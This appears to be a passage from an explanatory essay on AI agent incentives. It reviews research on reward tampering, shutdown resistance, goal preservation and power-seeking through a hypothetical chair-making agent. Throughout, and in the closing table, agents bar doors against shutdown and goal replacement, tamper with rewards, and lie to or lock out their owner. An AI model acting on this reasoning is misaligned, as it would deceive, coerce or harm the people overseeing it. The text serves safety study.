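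In the diagram, T is the rule that smiles count, and no arrow points to it. H is the teacher's state, and an arrow runs from it directly to U. The path D → H → U represents the drug's effect. Holtman objects that the definition still allows designers to "insert the mind of the human teacher directly into the path to value". He thinks the definition needs further constraints, and that finding them will require a causal model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

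The smiles example is limited evidence for the wider thesis, because a defender can reply that nobody careful would reward smiles and that a better goal would remove the problem. That reply doesn't work for the chairs example, because a hundred chairs is a sensible thing to want and the letter never mentions people.

The two cases differ in whether the agent still has an interest in people once the outcome is fixed. If a hundred undamaged chairs are certain to be standing in the workshop tonight whatever people do, the agent has no further interest in people, because they mattered only as a means. With the smiles, the teacher's face is itself the outcome, so fixing the outcome means fixing the teacher's state. The agent would have a reason to alter that state even if the teacher were powerless to stop it. The criterion doesn't distinguish these cases, since both have a path through H.

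If a goal is about people in the wrong way, a designer can replace it with a goal about something else. But if people matter only as a means to the goal, switching the product from chairs to tables doesn't help, because the owner can lock the door to stop table-making too. Both incentives can occur together. A teacher who dislikes needles may try to leave the room, which gives an agent pursuing her smiles a reason to lock her in.

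### Harm without an incentive

Agents also harm people they have no incentive to influence. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from Bob's decision to the car, but none runs from the car to his money. The loss of the car is a *side effect*, an effect of an agent's action that is not one of the agent's means to utility.

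To test whether an agent *intended* an outcome, they suppose that a different action was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. If that action would then be at least as good for the agent, the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting. Bob would have left the garage alone if the insurers had been certain to pay anyway, so he intended to get the money. But if Alice's car had been certain to burn anyway, he would still have lit the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

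The agent with the chairs, by contrast, does intend to keep people out. If people were guaranteed to behave the same with the doors open as with the doors barred, working with the doors open would be worth 99.1, more than the 94.1 the agent gets from barring them. It would then have no reason to bar them. By the same reasoning, Ward and colleagues conclude that a robot sent for coffee intends to resist being switched off on the way, just as it intends to get the beans.

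They prove that intention has the same path criterion as the instrumental control incentive, but the two are not the same. Intention concerns the reasons for the policy the agent actually chose. In the version where the penalty for damage is 20, the agent works openly and has an incentive on H, but it only tolerates people interfering on 20 days in a hundred and doesn't intend it.

An observer can run this test without looking inside the agent, by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model told him to take the aspirin if he wasn't allergic. By this test,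 the model intended to get an ambulance to him.

Another of their cases shows how the test can misfire. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him, but it is more likely that the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. An observer who changes one node in the agent's diagram must be sure not to change others, which is hard to check with a language model.

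An agent with no reason to harm someone may also have no reason to avoid harming her as a side effect. Suppose the fumes from the glue make a neighbour ill, and she has no way of affecting the chairs. If the letter gives her health no weight, the agent's expected utility is the same whether she is ill or well. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that removing an incentive therefore makes people safe only if the part of the world in question is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They think people's political preferences may be fairly stable. The neighbour's lungs are less stable, since fumes can damage them without the agent aiming to.

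Side effects can also turn into incentives. Once the neighbour works out where the fumes come from, she may call the police, who can stop the work. She now belongs in H, with a path from the agent's decision through her to its utility.

Even while the neighbour is outside H, what the agent does to the people in H may still harm her. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. For example, an agent with a reason to put the owner to sleep might pump gas into the building, and the neighbour would breathe it too.

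### The agent's own model

The definitions describe an agent that chooses optimally within a particular model, so the incentives they identify depend on that model. A designer's causal diagram of the workshop may be accurate and still give the wrong incentives if the agent models the workshop differently. Ward and colleagues illustrate the role of belief with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend the death he caused, because in his own model the pedestrian was someone else.

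*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two diagrams, one for the true structure of the environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. If the agent with the chairs believes that people will interfere on only one day in a hundred, it expects 99.1 from open work and leaves the doors alone. It stops leaving them alone once it learns that the true figure is twenty days in a hundred. Mistakes about T can matter too. An agent that wrongly believed it could change what the author wrote by altering the sheet of paper would have an incentive to alter it.

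Designers can give an agent an inaccurate model on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues built a simulated world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short way. They trained another agent to judge its plans in an altered model, where the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing is useless in that model, so this agent went the long way. If a random slip put the person in the river anyway, it took the short way.

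The real path and river were the same for both agents. The incentive disappeared because the second agent was optimal in a model without the arrow from its decision to the person's position. Holtman worries about the same reliance on a model in uninfluenceability, which Armstrong and colleagues define through the agent's prior beliefs about its environment rather than the environment itself. If the agent plainly can influence its reward, a prior that rules this out must contain some strange assumptions, and he suspects that these could make its behaviour unsafe or very inefficient. He tried to construct a simple example but didn't find one that made the point clear.

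Designers can't assume that a capable agent will stay ignorant of the people around it. Friedl and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to choose well under every change to its environment must have learned how cause and effect work in that environment. Such an agent would know that people can stop it and that it can stop them. It would also know of any route to T that the designers had missed.

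That result takes the agent's utility function as given, but training may not produce the one the designers intended. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If all the labels are right, a system that predicts correctness and a system that predicts what the engineer would say get identical scores in training. They prove that a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may produce the second, even with perfect feedback.

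A sealed letter can cause the same confusion as the owner's word "friendly". If the owner always reads the letter aloud correctly during training, the agent may learn to pursue whatever she reads out. The node that defines its goal then represents what she says, which the agent can directly influence through its decision, D.

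## Shutdown and rewriting: the goal's definition and the copy the agent runs

Even if training goes as the designers hoped and the workshop agent pursues what the author wrote in the letter, its program must still contain something that refers to the letter, and the agent must still work out what the letter means. People call the letter, the reference to it and the agent's interpretation of it "the goal", but they have more control over some of these than others.

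The *definition* is what the author wrote yesterday, which nobody can change now. The *stored goal* is the copy of the definition, or the pointer to it, in the agent's code that determines its choices. In the workshop, it could be a line of code that makes the agent maximise the utility described in yesterday's letter, and anyone with access to the machine can replace that line. The *goal estimate* is the agent's current belief about what the definition implies, such as an 80 per cent chance that the smudged word is "oak". A forger who can imitate the author's handwriting could change the estimate without touching the code. The sealed letter, Christiano's imagined person and the swapped question in QACI all prevent people from changing the definition, but people can still edit the stored goal and distort the estimate.

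At noon, the agent with the order for a hundred chairs expects to finish another 60 by evening, at one point each. The author no longer wants chairs and is on her way back from lunch. She could switch the agent off or replace its stored goal with one about stools. Either way it would make no more chairs, and stools score nothing under the letter. The agent can prevent both by barring the door before she arrives. It would again lose 5 points for damage, but it would score 60 − 5 = 55 instead of 0.

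The letter she wrote yesterday is the same in every case. The agent compares the futures at noon, when its stored goal still refers to the letter, so it counts the afternoon's chairs even in a future where it has been rewritten and would neither try to make chairs nor object to stools.

*Goal-content integrity* is Bostrom's term for an agent's reason to prevent changes to its final goals, which he considers in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can make exact copies of itself, so it may matter little whether a particular machine keeps running, as long as something still pursues the goal.

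The agent in QACI is a partial exception because it acts only once, and changing its stored goal afterward wouldn't affect that choice. But if its one action is to start a program that keeps running, it has a reason to choose a program that people can't stop or rewrite.

### Tampering with a reward function

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two reward functions. The *implemented* one is usually a program on a nearby computer that turns information about the world into the reward the agent receives. The *intended* one would reward the task the user has in mind. The user hopes the two will match as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the program or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking such a condition. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might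 write its own update that always gives it the maximum reward.

The test case is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the implemented reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The grid has one special square for rocks and one for diamonds, and standing on either switches the reward for that object between positive and negative. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

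When it chooses at time k, the ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

over all later times t. S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t is the reward function in place at that time. The agent can raise the total through S_t, which is the work the user wants, or through Θ_t. *Current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes the sum to

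Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent now scores every future state with the function it has when it chooses. Its choice can't change that function, so switching the signs afterwards no longer raises its score.

The agent's later choices will still follow whatever function is in place by then, so it might spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time inconsistency* (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

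A *TI-considering* agent predicts that a new reward function will change what it does later. Its action today can affect which function it has tomorrow, and that function will determine tomorrow's action. Because the agent scores the results of tomorrow's action by today's function, it has a reason to preserve today's function. In the grid, it avoids the special squares and the user, and gathers rocks.

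A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current function will determine all its later choices, even when that is false. Under this assumption, changing the function would not affect the world, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a change. It takes its normal route past the user. The user corrects the function, and the agent then gathers diamonds.

So the TI-considering agent is the one that protects its stored goal from its designers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version for agents that can rewrite themselves at will. If an agent foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its current utility function, it makes only changes that leave it acting optimally by that function. The drawback, they point out, is that the agent will resist if its designers got the function wrong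 and want to replace it.

The TI-ignoring agent loses its protection against damaging itself by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call a similar agent *ignorant* and prove that it is indifferent between altering itself and leaving itself alone, so it could wreck its own circuits without expecting any loss. The TI-ignoring agent also fails to prepare for corrections it could foresee. If the user has announced that the goal will switch from rocks to diamonds at noon, the agent still fills the goal area with rocks all morning.

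Its indifference also depends on how it models the world. The workshop agent could ignore changes to its stored goal and still predict that no chairs get made while the power is off. If it models a power cut as an event in the workshop rather than a change in its own choices, it has a reason to guard the plug. Everitt and colleagues also have to assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

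Designers may get one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest, based on earlier analyses, that some versions of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, naturally produce TI-considering agents, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may produce TI-ignoring ones.

### The stored goal of an agent with a fixed goal

In *direct learning*, one of the uninfluenceable designs Everitt and colleagues examine, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function itself and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. If it knows the user in the grid is trustworthy, it visits her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. Their diagram of this agent has no node for an implemented reward function. They say the design has no such function "at least on a conceptual level", though concrete algorithms may still use one.

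The machine in the workshop runs a program, so its diagram needs a node for the stored goal, G. Arrows run from living people to G, from G to the agent's later decisions, and from those decisions to the outcome. No new arrow reaches the author's letter, T, so the agent still can't influence the goal as defined there. But its decision can now affect utility by a second path, through people, because they can change G. Whether this path gives the agent a reason to interfere with them depends on whether the agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring about G, which holding the definition fixed doesn't determine.

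Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas in an uninfluenceable learner that ignores changes to its own learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to protect the old one.

Designers can also make an agent resist learning by confusing its stored goal with its current estimate of the goal. Suppose they implement learning by overwriting the stored goal with each new best guess. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that an agent that foresees this has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. For example, if its stored goal is "build it in oak", evidence for ash could cause that goal to be replaced. The agent doesn't have this problem if its stored goal is to build what the letter asks for, because the evidence then helps it work out what the letter says.

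An agent with a pointer to the letter may still ignore a correction. When the author asks for stools, it may conclude that she has changed her mind since yesterday and carry on with the chairs, correctly following the letter. But if it is wrong about how her remarks relate to the letter, it may also ignore her when she is correcting a misreading. Ryan Carey shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that such errors can lead an agent to disregard a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a form of direct learning.

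### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They argue that abandoning a goal never makes an agent fail to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take the means, it no longer has that goal.

A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* illustrates the argument with Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she no longer wants the wall blue and leaves it unpainted. The critic thinks she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but skips a step she needs to get one.

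Southan replied to another commenter that the argument isn't about specific utility functions and doesn't predict what an agent will do, so it is largely irrelevant to the workshop. Under the letter, the agent gets points for chairs finished by evening even if it has stopped caring about chairs, so an agent that maximises those points bars the door. An agent that left the door open would not be maximising this utility function, though philosophers can disagree about whether it would be irrational.

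The objection does show that having a goal doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to keep it. The reason comes from scoring the whole future by the present goal. Designers could instead build an agent that scores each moment by whatever goal it has at that moment. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call such agents *hedonistic* and prove that their best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently. Building such an agent would bring back the problem that the sealed letter was meant to solve.

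Decision theory also gives some support to the idea that agents tend to preserve their goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases its choices towards preserving them.

### Who controls the agent

A defender of fixed goals might argue that an agent with no stake in changing its goal has no stake in who controls it. If the agent can't use the goal's author to get an easier goal, it might as well leave her in control.

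This argument uses "goal" to mean both the definition in the letter, which determines how the results score, and the stored copy the agent runs. Whoever is at the keyboard can change the stored copy and so decide what the agent does this afternoon. The agent has nothing to gain from trying to change the definition, but it stands to lose 60 chairs if someone changes the copy.

Fixing the definition makes the author's position worse in one respect, because the agent no longer needs her present. The agent with the letter can score 55 while she stands outside, whereas an agent whose goal is to satisfy whatever wish she expresses at the end of the day needs her there to express it, even if it manipulates her first.

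The TI-considering agent would also bar the door to a thief, which the designers may well want. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The TI-considering agent can't provide that protection without also resisting its designers, because it treats anyone who would stop it from making chairs the same way.

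### When the agent would accept shutdown

Now suppose the author comes back with a faster machine. It will finish 90 chairs this afternoon if its stored goal points to the same letter, and none if it doesn't. Let p be the probability, in the old agent's estimate, that it does. Barring the door is still worth 55, so the agent accepts the replacement if

90p > 55

which means that p has to be above about 0.61. In general, an agent of this kind accepts shutdown if it expects the result to score at least as well, by the definition, as the best it could achieve by resisting. It doesn't need to survive, because the new machine will carry on with the letter.

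Some agents might require proof, rather than good odds, before accepting a replacement. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that his self-rewriting "Gödel machine" changes its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to its current one. An agent with the same requirement for replacements could reject a better machine because it couldn't complete the proof.

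If there is no replacement, the agent has a reason to accept shutdown when it expects its further work to do harm by the letter's standard. Finishing its task may not give it a reason to stop. Bostrom points out that an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep checking forever that it had made them, because each check removes a little more doubt. An agent that knows its estimate may be wrong can also have a reason to let a better-informed person switch it off, as *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes. Designers can also try to remove any preference about shutdown through *utility indifference*, which *Human Control* (2023) describes as a compensating reward tuned so that the agent neither seeks nor avoids shutdown.

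An agent that steps aside only for a successor with the same goal gives people little control. It also has a reason to influence which successor they choose, for instance by hiding the faults of a machine that would make more chairs at the author's expense. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a related risk, that an agent which learns from people's amendments to its goal has an incentive to manipulate them into removing restrictions that lower its score.

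As Carey points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed. Suppose a technician mistyped a date, so that the agent's goal points to the wrong letter, which orders coffins. The woman who wrote the intended letter finds the coffins and brings a new machine with the right pointer. The new machine would make no coffins, so the old agent bars the door. She could have persuaded it with evidence if it had only been slow or had misread her handwriting, but showing it the right letter won't help, because its code refers to the other one.

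## People as obstacles, resources and tools: the argument and its objections

The agent that makes coffins bars its door because the woman outside would stop it. An agent with the right letter, or with a goal that has nothing to do with carpentry, can have the same reason. The general argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. How well the agent fulfils its goal depends on what happens in the physical world.
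2. More resources and more freedom of action raise the fulfilment it can expect.
3. Living people hold resources, may interfere, may build rival agents, or can help.
4. The agent is able to manipulate or remove people, and gains more by doing so than it costs.
5. The goal gives too little weight to what happens to those people to outweigh the gain.

If all five premises are true, an agent that maximises expected utility will manipulate or remove people. None of the premises is about whether the agent can influence its goal. Suppose one agent wants a hundred chairs because a sealed letter orders them, and another wants them because it talked its owner into ordering them. Both need the same wood, and someone with a key could set either one back by an afternoon.

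The gain in the fourth premise must be relative to the best honest alternative. If the owner would happily stay away until six when asked, the agent gains nothing by locking her out.

The first premise is the easiest to grant, because carrying out even a purely mathematical task takes physical resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The agent in Christiano's design can't affect what the imagined person would conclude, but to work out her conclusion it also needs computers and electricity, which living people are using for other things.

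### Convergent goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable autonomous systems would have strong incentives to preserve themselves, keep their goals and amass resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom refined the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers, nearly all of whom stop for fuel wherever they are going.

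Bostrom offered the thesis as a way to predict what an agent will do when nobody knows its goal. He paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer from an agent's intelligence that it will care about people. He also said we could predict an agent's behavior if its designers had succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or if it were a copy of a human brain and had inherited that person's motives.

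Someone who has read the sealed letter can check the premises directly for the goal of making a hundred chairs, without knowing what most goals have in common. Wood and undisturbed hours obviously help. A claim about a wide range of goals is more useful for Christiano's design, because nobody can read the imagined person's conclusion in advance. That range is still narrower than all possible goals, because the person reflecting is human. Many objections to convergence apply to predictions made in complete ignorance of the goal, and they are weaker when somebody knows what the goal is.

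### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test Omohundro's argument. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in one of a finite number of states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A resource can be wood, energy, a machine or a technique. The agent's utility is the sum of separate utilities for the final state of each region. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's utility is the same whatever its final state.

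A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns every resource it uses and at some point yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate that energy back.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in some region, and let u be the highest score it can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from the region scores at most u elsewhere, and the region adds the same amount whatever its state, so the plan that uses its resources scores higher.

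Caring a little about the region doesn't change the result. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. Every optimal strategy still takes resources from it if

utility elsewhere with those resources > u + Δ

Suppose the workshop holds wood for 40 chairs, and the beams of the owner's house would bring the total to 100. If the house is worth at most 30 points under her letter, the agent takes the beams, because 100 is more than 40 + 30. If the house is worth 70 points and removing the beams would lose all 70, the agent leaves the house standing, because that is worth 40 + 70 = 110 points, more than the 100 from taking the beams.

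A toy universe of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X for disorder, illustrates the theorems. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region, and one region has weight zero. Suppose the agent stopped with two unburnt cells in that region while a 0 remained in a region it cared about. It could have burnt one of the cells and used the energy to turn the 0 into a 1, so stopping there was not optimal. If the other regions start with enough 0s, the agent burns all the cells in the zero-weight region, or all but one.

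The theorems guarantee that the agent takes resources, but not that anyone gets hurt. The agent could also get a "cheap lunch" from a neighbour who gives away her offcuts. The model contains no people who fight back, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it covers other agents only if the agent can predict the results of its actions among them. The agent acts in every region at once and only the final state counts, so taking the beams never delays the chairs. These simplifications make the fourth premise easier to satisfy in the model than in a workshop.

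The philosopher David Thorstad has a different complaint. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he finds the results for an indifferent agent plausible but hardly new. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning.

### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), tried to show that freedom of action helps with most goals. As Thorstad sets out their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so that a γ close to 1 makes it patient. They define the power of a state s as

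Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the part it gets just for being in s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose going into the yard gives the agent a copy of every option it would have in the shed, and perhaps more. Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They prove that the yard is more powerful than the shed under at least as many shuffles as the reverse. If the agent also can't reach either place by another route, then going into the yard is optimal under at least as many shuffles as going into the shed.

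A small example shows why an agent may avoid being switched off. The agent can either be switched off for good or keep running and end up in one of two other states. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, and a patient agent keeps running in the other four.

The proof assumes an agent that acts optimally in a finite world and receives rewards for states. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to do well by whatever goal one has, so an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks it. An agent that regarded shutdown as best could even seek this kind of power by shutting itself down.

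He also objects to the way the argument counts states. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where all it can do is something like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most goals would now favour entering Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Defenders could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, but this implies that the number of states is not a good guide to how the agent would treat being switched off.

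That is a serious problem for anyone who predicts behaviour by counting states, but the argument about the agent with the letter doesn't depend on a count. The agent makes no chairs while it is counting sheep or switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both, however many sheep there are.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent maximises the goal it has, not shuffled versions of it. He imagines four things he could do to an old lady in the street, and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. That doesn't show that he could easily have become a criminal. To forecast an agent's behaviour from a count of goals, one also has to argue that training could easily have produced the other goals.

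### Goals drawn at random

*Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow's draft of *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that power or resources would be useful to an agent from the claim that they would be worth pursuing. Bostrom's thesis combines the two, but the first can be true without the second. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his own aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

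To test the claim about pursuit, he supposes that an agent's desires are random. He expects no possible world to satisfy the agent better than any other, and he treats the values of different worlds as independent. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

With three or more options, one can still be more likely than the others to have the highest expected utility. If an option could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average of many random values, which tends to fall near the middle. If an option has only one possible result, its expected utility is a single random value, which varies more, so that option is more often the best and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example, the agent's chances of choosing each of three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Besides this bias towards leaving less to chance, he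 finds the bias towards preserving desires and a bias towards choices that lead to more choices.

He explains the third with a game in which the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. All plans but one begin by waiting, so a randomly chosen plan probably does too. However, keeping options open doesn't always protect the agent. If it can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives, most plans begin with Russian roulette.

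Gallow doubts that these biases would lead an agent to remove people. A world without people might offer it fewer choices, because other agents tend to force it to make decisions. Trying to remove people also leaves a lot to chance, since the result depends on how they respond.

A reader of the draft argued that Gallow had compared the wrong things. In the reader's example, an agent has a million steps to edit a world described by a thousand numbers. It can spend its first step on technology that makes every later edit ten times as large. A given plan that begins with technology may be no more likely to be preferred than one that doesn't, but almost all of the best plans could still begin with technology. Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in that case. More plans may begin that way, but they may also leave more to chance. The reader then proposed making the results certain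 and keeping the number of actions the same, so that neither bias would apply.

The reader is right that the premise about resources concerns first steps, not whole plans. Whether the first step benefits the agent depends on a further assumption about its desires. If each state's value is independent of its neighbours' values, reaching distant states is no better than reaching the same number of nearby ones. If value varies gradually from one state to the next, as it does when 41 chairs are worth slightly more than 40, larger changes to the world let the agent go further in the direction it prefers. The goals people would write down usually assign value in this gradual way.

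### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to both Gallow and Thorstad and finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to possible outcomes) it can bring about. His agents also have random goals, but he assumes less about them than Gallow does. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent cares about something.

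If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. More money or energy might have this effect, since it can raise the chance of success at almost anything. With a little idealisation, survival fits too, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

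Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is valuable in the same sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that his results also show what agents would give up for power. When the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, every agent that cares about something will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

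However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for all random agents, which position they are more likely to choose. In his example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the rest. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and wants to avoid the fourth is certain to get one it likes if it rules out the fourth, but has only a 5/6 chance if it raises the chance of a good one. An agent that likes just one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it by ruling out another outcome and a 1/2 chance by raising the chance of the one it likes. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

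Tarsney's limit matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that, so a good chance of something close to it will tempt most of them. If AI agents live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope to get close to absolute power and seeking power carries great risks, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. Much then depends on the fourth premise, that the agent could succeed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates his case against Turner and colleagues without addressing Tarsney's results.

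Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that such arguments need to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. In the five premises, "promote" means to raise expected utility. By that definition, even a tiny improvement promotes the goal, so the size of the improvement has to be weighed against what must be given up to achieve it.

### Goals that need little

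For some goals, more resources are almost useless. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

A *bounded* goal, one that the agent can fulfil completely, limits how much it can gain. Suppose a finished order of a hundred chairs is worth 100 points, anything less is worth nothing, and the agent is already 99 per cent sure of finishing. Complete control over everyone nearby could add at most 1 point to its expected score. If barring the doors would lose it 5 points for damage, the agent leaves them open. An agent that is supposed to make as many chairs as possible has no such limit, because it can always make more chairs with more wood, including the beams of another house.

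A ceiling does more to protect people who hold resources than people who are in the way. If there is an even chance that someone will stop the order, control over her is worth up to 50 points, even though the agent already has all the wood it needs. Someone standing in front of the shop can also delay the milk. Tarsney observes that an agent which finds most outcomes nearly perfect will especially want the power to prevent the few bad ones. For an agent with a modest order, those bad outcomes include people stopping the work.

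Designers could also build an agent that carries out any plan whose expected utility is above a set threshold, instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea, called *satisficing*, to Herbert Simon in 1956. They doubt that it is enough to make an agent safe, because building a second, powerful agent to do the job also meets the threshold.

### Manipulating people or removing them

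Even an agent that wants more power may have no reason to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer to one another. An agent can end that contest by removing people or by manipulating them until they defer, and the better method depends on how they could help or hinder it.

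Removing people makes sense for an agent when they are only obstacles or competitors. If they are useful, removing them also means losing their help, so an agent that needs them has a reason to manipulate them instead. Manipulation can also work on people who are obstacles, if they are open to persuasion.

In this example, the workshop's owner brings wood for 30 of the chairs, but there is an even chance she will close the workshop early, which would mean 60 fewer chairs. Lying to her reduces that chance to one in ten but loses the agent time equivalent to 1 chair. Locking her out removes the risk but causes damage equivalent to 5 chairs, and she stops bringing wood. The next week, a machine delivers the wood instead. The table shows the expected loss, in chairs.

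| What the agent does | If the owner brings the wood | If a machine brings the wood |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 30 | 30 |
| Lies to her | 7 | 7 |
| Locks her out | 35 | 5 |

While the agent needs her to bring the wood, its best plan is to lie to her, and locking her out would be worse for it than leaving her alone. Once it can get by without her, it locks her out because it no longer needs her, even though she is no more likely to interfere than before. Automating people's work can therefore shift an agent's best plan from manipulation to removal.

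Time can have the same effect. A lie that has a one-in-ten chance of failing each week, independently of the other weeks, has only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten weeks. A lock that works keeps people out without further deception. But if the job ends this afternoon, the lie may be all the agent needs.

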